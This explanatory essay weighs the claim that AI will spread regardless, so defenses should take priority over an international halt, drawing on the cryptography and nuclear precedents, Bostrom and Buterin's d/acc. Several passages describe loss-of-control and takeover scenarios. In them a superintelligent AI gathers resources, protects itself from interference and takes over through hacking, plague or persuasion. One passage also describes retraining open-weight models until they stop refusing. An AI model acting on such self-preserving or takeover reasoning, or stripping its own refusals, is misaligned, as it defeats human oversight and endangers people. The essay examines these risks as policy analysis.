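# The argument that AI will spread regardless, so defense beats a halt

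## The argument and the terms it uses

People can use artificial intelligence (AI) to do harm, and many researchers fear that more capable systems could escape human control. One proposed response is a halt, meaning an enforced stop to the development of more capable general AI, usually through an international agreement. Some technologists, investors and policy researchers reject a halt because they think AI will spread regardless. They argue that no authority can confine a powerful capability to a few developers for long, because it becomes cheaper to reproduce, rivals catch up, and some rivals publish their models for anyone to download. They conclude that society should put its effort into defenses, such as more secure software and faster detection of disease outbreaks. Advocates of a halt answer that the most dangerous systems have not been built yet, so nobody can copy them.

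### How developers make a model and how others copy it

This dispute is about general-purpose AI, in which a single model can write software, answer scientific questions and hold a conversation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), to which more than 100 independent experts contributed, describes how developers build such a model. The model is a network of simple processing units, and the strength of each connection between two units is a number called a weight. In pre-training, the first stage, developers feed the network billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound. When it makes a mistake, an algorithm adjusts the weights so that the network does better on the next attempt. Pre-training takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. In post-training, developers refine the model with further examples and with feedback that rewards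 good answers. They also teach it to refuse harmful requests. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. It is a rough measure of how large and expensive a training run is. Algorithmic efficiency is how little compute a developer needs to reach a given level of performance, so better algorithms make the same performance cheaper to reach.

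What a model learns in training is stored in its weights, a computer file that costs almost nothing to copy. Anyone who has the file can skip the training and needs only enough hardware to run the model, which is far less than the developer needed to train it.

Companies therefore choose carefully who gets the file. Many keep it on their own servers and let customers send requests through an app or a programming interface, so they can watch for abuse, block a user or withdraw the model. Others release an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Such a release is often wrongly called "open source", though it usually leaves out the training code and data. These releases greatly help researchers and companies with little money, but the developer permanently gives up control of the model. Hosting sites can delete the file, but people who have already downloaded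 it can keep it and post it elsewhere. They can also retrain the model on harmful examples until it no longer refuses harmful requests, and the developer cannot make them install a correction.

A rival can also copy much of a model's ability without obtaining its weights. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", and some researchers have produced highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples. A rival might instead steal the weights, although the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, public case of this as of December 2025.

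Step-by-step reasoning in writing was an early example of a capability that spread from a leading laboratory to a downloadable model. In September 2024, OpenAI previewed o1, a model trained to work through a problem step by step before answering, and kept its weights private. About four months later, in January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, which performed comparably to o1 on several benchmarks, the standardized tests that developers use to compare models.

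### Misuse, loss of control and superintelligence

Misuse is harm done by people who use AI as a tool, such as a criminal group that has a model write malicious code or a terrorist who asks one for help with a pathogen. Loss of control is harm done by AI systems acting against the wishes of those who run them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the phrase only for scenarios in which nobody controls the system and there is no clear way to regain control. Based on evidence from before December 2025, the report assessed that AI systems at the time lacked the abilities for this but were improving in relevant ones, such as working without supervision.

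The fear of losing control comes from the way developers make models. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) explains that a model's behavior emerges from an automated process that sets hundreds of billions to trillions of weights. Because engineers don't write that behavior line by line, they can't debug it as they would an ordinary program. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that campaigns for a halt. MIRI most fears superintelligence, which is AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks. Clearer Thinking's *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (2026), a podcast episode with MIRI's Malo Bourgon, contrasts superintelligence with "merely better chatbots".

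The risk of misuse grows with the number of people who have a capability, since any of them might use it to attack. That number hardly matters for superintelligence if MIRI is right. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its proposal starts from the premise that catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone, anywhere builds a superhuman AI with present methods.

### The five steps

Proponents seldom write out the full argument, which is given in order below. In it, the "frontier" means the most capable AI systems at a given time.

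1. A capability reached at the frontier gets cheaper every year.
2. Followers soon reach it too, and some publish the weights, which nobody can recall.
3. So no halt or access control keeps the capability from dangerous actors for long at an acceptable cost.
4. Defenses can become good enough in time.
5. So effort should go into defense and not into a halt.

The first step concerns a fixed capability, a level of ability that stays the same as the frontier advances. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner gives the example of being able to help a novice hack the US power grid, and distinguishes policies aimed at such a level from policies aimed at the frontier. Each year's best model tends to cost more to train than the previous year's, but the cost of matching last year's best falls. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the cost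 of using a model at a given benchmark score also falls, by a factor of roughly five to ten each year.

The second step depends on fast followers, developers that reproduce a leader's capabilities soon after they appear. In Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the research group reported that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics chip trailed the frontier by a year or less on several measures. Joshua Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, put the lag of open-weight models at only a few months. (The models in Epoch AI's comparison have to fit on a home computer, so a longer lag is to be expected there.)

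The phrases "for long" and "at an acceptable cost" make the third step more modest than the word "unstoppable" suggests. Few proponents deny that restrictions can delay AI's spread. Toner herself favors some delay before the newest capabilities appear in open models. She objects to trying to keep a fixed capability out of circulation indefinitely, which means policing more and more people as the capability gets cheaper. The International Center for Law & Economics' *You Can't Export-Control the Future* similarly argues that AI is starting to look less like uranium and more like malware, so policy should concentrate on securing and monitoring the systems people use. Others would accept only part of this step. Joe Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, agrees that developers lose control once they publish weights, but maintains that export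 controls can still work at the right chokepoints.

To get from "we cannot contain it" to "we should defend against it instead", the argument needs a fourth step, that the defenses will work. This step often goes unstated. Toner complains that many advocates of open models stop once they have argued that restriction would be draconian and would fail, which "doesn't help at all with the underlying problem". The complaint is logically correct, because the first three steps establish at most that a dangerous capability will end up in dangerous hands. Someone could accept all three, doubt that defenses will hold, and become more eager to stop the next capability before any developer reaches it.

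That claim requires defenses to be both strong enough and ready soon enough. The time available to prepare them runs from when a capability first appears at the frontier to when it becomes widely available, a period Toner calls an adaptation buffer. The work needed in that time depends on the threat. Defending against cyberattacks might mean finding and repairing flaws in the software that runs power plants and hospitals, while defending against engineered diseases might mean screening orders for synthetic DNA or stockpiling protective equipment.

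One proponent, Saxe, does argue for the fourth step in cybersecurity. Saxe points out that defenders outnumber attackers, own more computing hardware, and control the software under attack, so they can check it with AI before releasing it. This argument may not apply to other fields. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls current efforts to make society more resilient to AI "uneven and largely untested", and treats it as an open question whether attackers or defenders will gain more from AI, even in cybersecurity.

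Popular versions can reduce the fourth step to a single sentence. In a personal newsletter, *OpenAI and Anthropic Both Lost Control of Their AI in July*, Rachelandthecity (2026) describes several open-weight models that are stored on a home gaming computer and run without a connection to a data center. The newsletter then says that AI "got us into this mess" and is the only thing that can get us out.

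The conclusion also combines two separable claims, that society should build defenses and that it should not attempt a halt. Almost everyone in the debate accepts the first. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* recommends defenses as one of several layers, alongside safeguards inside the models and risk management by their developers. The dispute is over whether defenses can replace a halt.

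### Two meanings of "unstoppable"

A person who calls AI unstoppable may mean capabilities that already exist. In that sense, the word is almost literally true of any model whose weights are public, because a treaty signed tomorrow would not remove the files from the computers of people who have already downloaded them.

Or the person may mean that nobody can prevent the *next* capability. Anna August (2026), in *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI*, suggests that slowing the AI race may not be possible, and that race is over what developers will build. The investor Ben Horowitz seems to have meant something similar when he told a Biden administration official that regulating AI means regulating math. He discusses the exchange in *Ben Horowitz* (2026), a podcast episode by Horowitz, Diamandis and colleagues.

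The first two steps of the argument describe how a capability spreads after a frontier developer has reached it. Distillation is the clearest example, because the student model learns from an existing teacher model and the method cannot by itself produce something better than the best existing model. To extend the argument to unbuilt systems, a proponent has to add that some developer will reach the next capability whatever the others do. Falling costs lend this some support. If algorithms keep improving during a halt, many more companies will be able to afford a training run that only a handful could afford at the start, and inspectors will have to look for ever smaller data centers. MIRI's researchers accept a version of this worry about their own proposed agreement. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) consider the version published that July technically sufficient to prevent superintelligence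 if governments adopted it today, but warn that new capabilities or new methods of development could weaken it.

Some advocates of a halt rely on the same distinction. In *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, danielms (2026) wants to stop frontier development and argues that this does not require banning open-weight models. The writer, who discloses at the outset working for a company that serves open-weight models, argues that those now available are not capable enough to start improving themselves and that smaller laboratories lack the compute to use them that way. Toner, who argues against nonproliferation, makes the same distinction, stating that her case covers neither policies aimed at the frontier nor the risk of an AI takeover.

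### Who holds which position

The best-known program for putting defense first is defensive acceleration, or d/acc, which means speeding up technologies that protect people relative to those that help attackers. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed it in *My techno-optimism* (2023), where he also favored technologies that spread power out. In *d/acc* (2025) he wrote that strategies of slowing technology down "cannot work forever", but he would accept a temporary worldwide cut in the computing power available for AI if weaker measures proved insufficient. Saxe and the International Center for Law & Economics also conclude that defense should come first, arguing from security and economic policy, while Toner reaches that conclusion only for misuse.

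Some people oppose a halt for reasons other than the spread of AI. In *Press Play To Continue*, Anton Leicht argues that even people who care mainly about catastrophic risk should oppose a pause, because its most likely forms would set safety back and because the idea is damaging the politics of AI. Other people expect dangerous capabilities to spread by default but want to prevent this with restrictions. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, whose proposal Toner was answering, would track advanced chips, guard model weights and build stronger safeguards into models, so that terrorists never get the most dangerous ones.

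MIRI, the most prominent organization calling for a halt, wants it to last until developers can build superintelligence safely. MIRI answers the objection that other countries would carry on by arguing that a coalition could enforce a halt without every country's participation if it controlled advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* notes that a halt can also attract people who do not share MIRI's main fear, since it would limit misuse and mass unemployment too. In the US Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would also pause advanced AI development.

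Supporters of pacing fall between these camps. They would slow frontier development without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July on one such plan, from the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and co-authors. They want the United States and China to agree to a verified slowdown, under which companies in several countries would continue toward superintelligence while disclosing everything except the model weights.

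## Before 2023: technologies that spread and technologies that were held back

The claim that AI will spread regardless is partly about how technologies spread in general, and history offers evidence for and against it. The US government tried for decades to confine strong cryptography and failed. Nuclear weapons, however, have spread to far fewer countries than officials once feared.

### How the US government lost control of cryptography

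Cryptography scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. For most of the 20th century, governments were almost the only users of strong cryptography, which required special machines or mainframe computers costing millions of dollars. *Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015) traces the end of that near-monopoly to 1976, when Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a method called public-key cryptography. Until then, two people had to agree on a secret key before they could exchange scrambled messages. With public-key cryptography, each person has two linked keys and publishes one of them. Anyone can scramble a message with the public key, but only the private key can unscramble it, so strangers can communicate securely. A year later, three mathematicians at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) turned the idea into a working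 system, RSA.

The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, first tried to restrain the research. According to the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), an NSA employee warned a professional society of engineers that a talk by Hellman and other Stanford researchers might break export law. The agency also hoped that an academic committee would recommend legal limits on publication. The committee proposed only that authors submit their papers voluntarily, as Diffie and Landau (2000) recount in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*. (This is the same Diffie, who was an opponent of the government's policy as well as a historian of it.)

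Controlling products worked much better. The government classed encryption as a munition, so exporters needed a separate license for each sale, naming the final customer. American computer companies typically made more than half their sales abroad, and producing a second, stronger version for the home market was expensive, so the export rules also weakened the security of products sold in the United States. In 1992 the government agreed to approve software quickly if its keys were no longer than 40 bits. A personal computer of the time could crack a 40-bit key in about a month.

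Cheaper computing undermined this arrangement. RSA at first needed more processing power than ordinary people had, but by the early 1990s it could run on a home computer. In 1991 the programmer Philip Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), an email encryption program with keys far longer than the export rules allowed. A federal grand jury investigated for more than a year and then dropped the case without explanation. MIT's press published the program's source code as a book, in a typeface that a scanner could easily read, and the government did not contest the implied claim that the First Amendment protected it. Meanwhile, foreign firms were selling encryption products to which US rules did not apply. *International Cryptography* (Schneier, 1999) cited several studies that had found hundreds of these products.

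The government also tried to shape the market by proposing the Clipper Chip in 1993, a microchip for telephones that offered strong encryption but left the government a copy of each key. Privacy groups and computer companies fought the plan, and in 1994 the computer scientist Matt Blaze showed that users could get around the government's access. *A Milestone in Encryption Control* attributes the end of the wider key-storage policy mainly to industry's argument that it would stunt the American technology sector. After several partial concessions, the government freed most retail encryption products from export limits in January 2000.

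This is good evidence that software is hard to contain, but Diffie and Landau judge that export controls succeeded for forty of their fifty years. They attribute the collapse largely to the internet, which created commercial demand for encryption that was too strong to ignore, and to open-source software, which often has no single manufacturer for a government to hold responsible.

The outcome was benign because encryption favors the defender. Each bit added to a well-designed key doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try but adds very little work for the user. Breaking a 56-bit key therefore takes 2^16, or about 65,000, times as much work as breaking a 40-bit key. As computers got faster, users could stay ahead by lengthening their keys. Kehl and colleagues, arguing against new limits on encryption, credit its spread with making online banking and electronic medical records possible.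 Intelligence agencies and the police lost some access to communications. But if faster computers had made codes easier to break than to strengthen, the same spread of knowledge and hardware would have exposed bank accounts and state secrets. AI has no comparable rule favoring the defender. A model that finds flaws in software can help people repair them or exploit them.

### Why nuclear weapons spread slowly

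Five countries had tested nuclear weapons by 1968, when the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature. Many officials expected that number to climb quickly, and President John F. Kennedy had warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have the weapons in the 1970s. The philosopher Nick Bostrom counted nine nuclear-armed countries in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), and there were still nine in 2025: the original five plus India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea.

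Secrecy did little to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union tested a bomb only four years after the United States, and Bostrom notes that it would have needed only another year or two without its spies. In the late 1970s the American magazine *The Progressive* decided to publish secrets of the hydrogen bomb, despite a legal challenge from the Department of Energy. But a government that knows the design still needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both of which are difficult and expensive to make. Making them requires reactors or enrichment plants, which inspectors and foreign intelligence agencies can look for.

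The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2026, think this bottleneck made nuclear nonproliferation at least somewhat enforceable. Even so, nonproliferation took decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. They see no physical equivalent for AI, whose core techniques are well known, and expect any attempt at nonproliferation to erode constantly. Advocates of a halt reply that advanced chips are such a bottleneck.

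New methods can also make a bottleneck less restrictive. Bostrom would discourage research into enriching uranium with lasers, because any process that used less energy or a smaller plant would make bombs easier to get. Better algorithms would similarly weaken a limit on AI chips.

The nuclear case is a stronger precedent for restricting access than for a halt. The Non-Proliferation Treaty allowed five countries to keep their weapons, and the world's stock reached 70,000 warheads at the peak of the Cold War. Most of the scientists who built the first bomb had favored putting nuclear energy under international control, but they had little say in the decision. A halt to frontier AI would resemble that failed plan for international control, because it would have to bind the leading countries as well as those behind them.

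### Technologies that people chose not to pursue

Some valuable technologies have made little progress although many countries could develop them. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, lists more than a dozen fields that people have slowed for reasons of safety or ethics, including nuclear energy, geoengineering and the genetic modification of food. Grace concludes that people make real choices about technology, and that the economic pressure to develop it is weaker than commonly thought. Development can also be slow without opposition. Nobody was trying to stop penicillin, but after Alexander Fleming noticed the mold's effect on bacteria in 1928, nobody made a serious attempt to turn it into a drug until 1939.

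Human cloning and the genetic alteration of humans are among the closest cases to a lasting worldwide halt. Countries barely pursue either, even without explicit coordination, although Grace thinks pursuing them would make countries more competitive. Chinese authorities imprisoned a scientist who edited the genes of babies. One objection to using these cases as a precedent for AI is that the temptation is weak, since a country that altered its children would wait decades for any advantage, while a company can sell a better AI model as soon as it is ready. Another is that the norm did not stop the Chinese scientist. A single violation does limited harm in gene editing, but on MIRI's premise a single superintelligence would be enough for catastrophe.

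The US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium, from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the infection was killing about 500,000 people a year worldwide. The ban shows that regulators can hold back a technology for decades despite a very strong reason to proceed. But no government feared that a rival would gain power by getting the vaccine first.

In the 1970s, biologists organized a brief moratorium on research with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, and then replaced it with guidelines that prohibited certain experiments. The field later became a large industry, so the episode is a better precedent for pacing AI development than for halting it. The ban on biological weapons shows that compliance can be hard to verify. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention against them and then ran a large secret program,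 which was hard to detect because much of the work looked like ordinary research.

The evidence from all these cases is limited. Technologies that nobody pursued leave few traces, so any list of them is probably incomplete. People may also still take up a technology they have avoided for fifty years.

Many people reject restraint in AI because, they say, reckless countries will win if careful ones slow down. Grace answers with a simple game in which two players each choose whether to build. A player gives up 1 unit to build, and one who builds alone takes the other's 10 units. Each player does better by building, whatever the other does, which makes the game an arms race. Grace then adds a 50% chance that both players lose 10 units if anyone builds. Now a player who expects the other to hold back does better by also holding back, which gives a payoff of 0 instead of an average of −1. Building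 is still better if the other player is expected to build, with an average payoff of −6 instead of −10.

With these payoffs, building is always better if the chance of disaster is below 45%, and never better if it is above 90%. In between, the best choice is to do whatever the other player does. The payoffs are invented, as Grace stresses, so the thresholds don't apply to real policy. The game does show that the objection about rivals depends on how dangerous each government believes AI to be. A government must be worried enough about the danger to see a reason to negotiate instead of an arms race.

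### Which features AI shares with the earlier cases

A model whose weights are public behaves much like encryption software. Training a new frontier model has more in common with making a bomb.

| Technology | Cost to a newcomer | Visibility | Physical bottleneck | Military value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption software in the 1990s | Almost nothing | Low; runs on a personal computer | None | High, mainly for intelligence |
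| Nuclear weapons | Very high | High; needs reactors or enrichment plants | Plutonium or enriched uranium | Very high |
| Human cloning | A skilled laboratory | Low until a birth | None comparable | Little for decades |
| Running a published AI model | The hardware to run it | Low | Weak | Depends on the model |
| Training a frontier AI model | Hundreds of millions of dollars | High; needs large data centers | Advanced chips | Potentially very high |

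Better algorithms would gradually reduce the cost and visibility given in the last row. A halt would also face an unusual combination of opponents, because advanced AI has both commercial and military value. Encryption's commercial value turned the computer industry against controls on it, and the military value of nuclear weapons led the leading powers to keep them. Grace points out that anyone convinced that a superintelligence would destroy its owner along with everyone else would have no such incentive to build one. People could still build one by mistake, or because they were not convinced.

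### Bostrom on what arrives, and in what order

Bostrom had stated the idea of inevitability more exactly in *The Future of Humanity* (2009). His technological completion conjecture holds that, unless scientific and technological development effectively ceases, people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. He reasons that neglected technologies get easier to develop as instruments and general knowledge improve, until even a tiny effort succeeds. He says the conjecture could be false if a capability is physically possible but too difficult to reach however long people try, or if people carry on with science in general but never develop the one technology that would provide a particular capability.

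A permanent ban on superintelligence would require that second exception, but a temporary halt would not, because the conjecture includes no timeline. The conjecture also doesn't imply that people will use a capability once they have it.

Bostrom can accept that a technology is coming and still want to change when it arrives. His principle of differential technological development, first published in 2002, is to slow dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce risks to humanity's survival. Ideally, a protective technology arrives before the threat it protects against, or soon after if not. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he applies this to biology, recommending better monitoring of disease outbreaks and reconsidering work on DNA synthesis machines. Vitalik Buterin's defensive acceleration later drew on the same idea.

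Bostrom also responds to scientists who say that somebody else will make the discovery anyway. He argues that their work would be a waste of money if it had no effect on when the discovery is made, and that bringing the discovery forward by even a month could matter if the technology poses a risk every month until defenses are ready.

The principle assumes that people can tell in advance which technologies are dangerous. Ćirković's *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* proposes a map of possible technologies to show where the dangerous ones lie. Even a perfect map would not help if attackers still had the advantage after both sides had developed everything they could. Bostrom doubts that differential development could solve such a case.

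In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put any back. Most have been white (beneficial) or gray (mixed), but a black ball would by default destroy the civilization that drew it. He imagines that physicists in the 1930s had discovered how to set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. The government could try to ban nuclear physics, but students would work out why it was banned, and scientists abroad would find the same method. It could confiscate glass, but pieces would remain everywhere. Some people would use the weapon even if it killed them, so deterrence would not stop them.

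Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing serious crimes, no authority can reliably settle the gravest disputes between states, and people's motives vary widely. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade. He does not claim the hypothesis is true, only that nobody should be confident it is false.

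Bostrom agrees with the proponents of defense that dangerous knowledge spreads, but he does not assume that a defense will exist. For a weapon that individuals can make, his remedy is policing thorough enough to intercept almost every attempt. One version would have everyone wear cameras and microphones, with AI flagging suspicious behavior for human officers. He calculates that this would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world economic output. For dangers that come from states, his remedy is a global authority able to enforce agreements.

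Bostrom presents this as one reason in favor of surveillance and global governance, but leaves open whether they would be desirable overall, since they could also help despots stay in power. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubted that technology was making the world more vulnerable in this way and warned against relying too heavily on governance. Waiting for proof is also risky, however, because Bostrom estimates that such a system would take many years to build, while an attack could come with only hours or days of warning.

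## 2023 to 2025: Vitalik Buterin's case for defensive acceleration

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The laboratories were to use the time to agree on safety rules. If they did not act quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. Elon Musk and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell signed the letter, but no leading laboratory paused.

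Vitalik Buterin published *My techno-optimism* in November 2023, a month after the investor Marc Andreessen issued a manifesto for faster technological progress. Buterin thought that people worried about AI were mostly telling developers to stop, and that defensive acceleration (d/acc) would give those developers something profitable to build instead. When he appeared on the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2024, the host remarked that the essay had won praise from both people who wanted to speed AI up and people who wanted to slow it down.

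### The cost of delay, and the exception for AI

Buterin starts from the benefits of technology. Life expectancy rose so much over the last century, in rich and poor countries alike, that the gains outweigh even the world wars and the Spanish flu. He considers a decade of delay extremely harmful, and he worries that slowing one field will slow others that depend on it. But he doesn't think the problems technology causes fix themselves. The ozone layer is recovering because governments agreed to protect it, and solar panels improved because people who worried about the climate spent decades developing and funding them.

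Buterin makes an exception for AI because he compares it to the arrival of a more intelligent species rather than to the printing press. A superintelligent AI with almost any goal would have reason to gather resources and protect itself from people who might interfere. If it turned against humanity, it might leave no survivors, whereas he expects that some people would live through a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. Even if people survived, he fears they would end up as the machines' pets. The essay cites a 2022 survey in which machine-learning researchers put the chance that AI will kill everyone at 5% to 10% on average. Before OpenAI previewed o1, Buterin told 80,000 Hours that his own estimate for a terrible outcome had dropped from about 10% to 8% or 9%, partly because AI had advanced less in the previous year than many people expected.

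### Concentrated power and inevitable spread

Buterin also fears what a few people could do with AI. The rulers of past empires could not watch everyone, so their opponents could regroup somewhere out of reach. With AI to interpret surveillance data, a political elite of 500 people might control a country, and robot soldiers would not refuse orders the way human soldiers sometimes have.

This fear leads him to reject two plans for superintelligence. One would have a single international organization build it. The other is a "pivotal act", in which whoever first has a powerful AI uses it in one decisive action to stop anyone else from building a dangerous one. Both plans give a small group enormous power and rely on that group to behave well. OpenAI had just shown how that can go wrong when its board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, and refused to explain why, and employees threatened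 to quit en masse.

In nine online polls, Buterin also asked people whether they would prefer one organization to get advanced AI ten years before anyone else or everyone to wait ten years. Most respondents preferred to wait in all nine polls, by at least two to one in seven of them. The polls are weak evidence of what the wider public thinks. Michael Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, pointed out that many of Buterin's followers are interested in alternatives to state-run currency, so they could be expected to oppose centralized solutions. Buterin wondered whether an outright ban on extremely advanced AI research might be more popular than licensing a few developers, which is hard to reconcile with his view that the spread of AI is unstoppable.

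The essay's main statement about inevitable spread is a single sentence, in which Buterin writes that someone will eventually create a superintelligent AI unless a world government becomes powerful enough to find and stop every small group experimenting with laptops and individual chips. He uses this claim to argue for brain–computer interfaces, which might let people keep up with AI by merging with it, but not to argue for vaccines or secure software. By contrast, his distrust of central control appears throughout the essay, and he gives it as his reason for looking for a new philosophy.

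Proof that a treaty could hold would refute the claim that AI will spread regardless, but it would not reassure Buterin, because a body strong enough to enforce the treaty is one of the things he fears. He has said that once such a body existed, people would try to seize it for other ends, such as banning genetic engineering that would make humans more intelligent.

Another way to prevent a monopoly is to have many developers of similar strength keep each other in check. Buterin doubts that this would last. Ethereum's developers wanted no single program to run more than half of their network, and the leading program's share fell from above 70% to below 45%, but only because people worked at it. Competition between AI developers might be even less stable. Buterin told 80,000 Hours that ordinary exponential growth preserves the ratio between leader and follower, while faster-than-exponential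 growth increases it. A developer with a one-year lead stays twice as capable as its rival if abilities double every year, but becomes four times as capable if the doubling time shrinks to six months.

### Four kinds of defense

Buterin prefers technologies that make attacks harder no matter who is in charge, and he thinks they also protect freedom. Switzerland, for instance, could leave much power to its cantons partly because its mountains made it hard to invade.

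*My techno-optimism* divides defense into four kinds. Physical defense includes anti-missile systems, but Buterin is more interested in helping people survive when supply chains break down, which he expects would cause most deaths in a nuclear war. His example is Starlink, the satellite internet service that helped keep Ukraine connected after Russia's invasion. Biological defense means making it harder for disease to spread, for instance by filtering indoor air. He imagines a system that would detect an outbreak automatically and get a nasal-spray vaccine to people around the world within a month. He argues that governments would then not need mandates.

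Cyber defense deals with attacks where everyone can agree who the attacker is, such as theft from a digital wallet. Web browsers provide this defense by keeping online applications away from the other files on a computer. So do zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method that could let people prove they are citizens of a country without revealing who they are. Information defense is for cases where people disagree about who is misleading whom. Buterin admires Community Notes, the system on the social network X that attaches a correction to a post if users from across the political spectrum approve the correction.

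Many of these measures would be useful even if fears about AI turned out to be wrong. In *d/acc*, published in January 2025, Buterin matched three of them to ways an AI might take over: hacking computers, creating a plague, or persuading people to trust it or distrust each other.

### Whether anyone can tell which technologies are defensive

Like Bostrom's principle of differential technological development, d/acc requires people to know in advance which technologies are defensive. Nielsen, a researcher at the Astera Institute, thinks this is often hard. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024), he reports that well-informed people often call the answer obvious but give opposite answers. His examples include the missile shield that President Ronald Reagan proposed in the 1980s. Each superpower's ability to strike back deterred the other from attacking. A shield sounds defensive,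 but a country that could block retaliation would have less to fear from striking first, and its rival might do something rash before the shield was ready.

The same problem affects technologies that Buterin recommends. Brain–computer interfaces might help people keep up with AI, but they might also let a company or government influence what people think. Even a vaccine could help an attacker that vaccinated its own population and then released the disease. Nielsen also cites Bostrom's original 2002 paper on the principle, which recommended getting superintelligence early because it would help defend against dangerous nanotechnology. Nielsen suspects that few people today would count superintelligence as a defensive technology.

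Experts can misjudge even a device they designed themselves. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) gives the example of Castle Bravo, a 1954 American hydrogen bomb test. Its designers expected a yield of 6 megatons, but it yielded 15, and the fallout exposed more than a thousand people to serious radiation.

Buterin had anticipated part of this objection. He conceded that some technologies would be hard to classify, but compared the problem to defining "freedom", an idea people find useful even though they argue about where it applies. This answer works well for air filters, which are very difficult to turn into a weapon, but less well for brain–computer interfaces and AI itself, where a mistake would do the most harm. Nielsen still supports the principle. He accepts that vaccines reduce risk on balance, and wants independent evaluators to keep checking whether a line of work makes people safer.

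Another of Nielsen's objections would apply even if every technology could be reliably labeled. He worries about "recipes for ruin", technologies that could destroy civilization and would be trivial to make if people knew how. Nielsen finds d/acc sensible if no such recipes exist. If they do, he thinks the only safeguard is not to discover them, and d/acc offers no way to avoid discovering them.

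### Who would pay for defense

Nielsen also asks how markets would have to change to make safety profitable. Companies tend to supply too little safety because much of the benefit goes to people who don't pay for it. He notes that the makers of COVID-19 vaccines captured almost none of the value they created, and thinks the world would be better off in the long run if they had earned ten times as much.

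In *d/acc*, Buterin gives two partial answers. One is liability, the right to sue whoever caused a harm. He would start with the people who use AI, since they decide what it does. Some users are anonymous or could never pay for a catastrophe, so he would also consider liability for companies that build AI or offer it as a service. He also suggests holding people liable if an AI hijacks their equipment and uses it to do catastrophic harm. This would give every owner of a data center or biology laboratory a financial reason to secure it.

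Buterin prefers liability to rules based on how much a model cost to train. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Soon afterward, DeepSeek spent about $6 million to train a model that Buterin considered state-of-the-art. But he admits that liability would not restrain militaries, which he considers the most likely source of an AI catastrophe. It also would not help after a disaster so large that nobody could pay the damages or nobody was left to sue.

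His other answer is to raise money for projects that benefit everyone but have no obvious way to charge for the benefit. Deciding who deserves the money is difficult because people are bad at judging large questions. In one study, people offered about $80 whether they were saving 2,000 birds or 200,000. Buterin's proposed method, "deep funding", asks jurors a narrower question, such as which of two projects contributed more to a third and by how much. AI models then estimate the comparisons the jurors did not make, and the models that agree best with the jurors determine how the money is divided. The method could improve how a fund spends its money, but someone still has to supply the money.

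### The soft pause

Buterin was most persuaded by the criticism that defenses would not be ready in time. If human-level AI is three years away and superintelligence another three, critics argued, people also have to slow the dangerous technology down. He had no specific plan for that in 2023. In *d/acc* he offered one as a fallback, in case liability was not enough. The world would develop the ability to impose a "soft pause", cutting available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years at a critical moment.

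He describes one way to do it with hardware. Manufacturers would build a secure component into industrial AI chips that let them keep running only if they received three signatures every week from major international bodies, including at least one with no military ties. The same signatures would work for every chip, so a body that withheld its signature would stop all of them. The signers could not exempt themselves or single out a rival, which fits Buterin's distrust of central power. Consumer devices would be unaffected, and he expects the nuisance of going online every week to discourage anyone from extending the system to them.

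The system would not cover chips made without the component. If every new chip had one and all the old chips stayed in use, total computing power would have to grow tenfold before the system covered 90% of it, and a hundredfold before it covered 99%. Governments would therefore have to agree to the plan well before they needed it. Proposals for a longer-lasting treaty also rely on monitoring chips.

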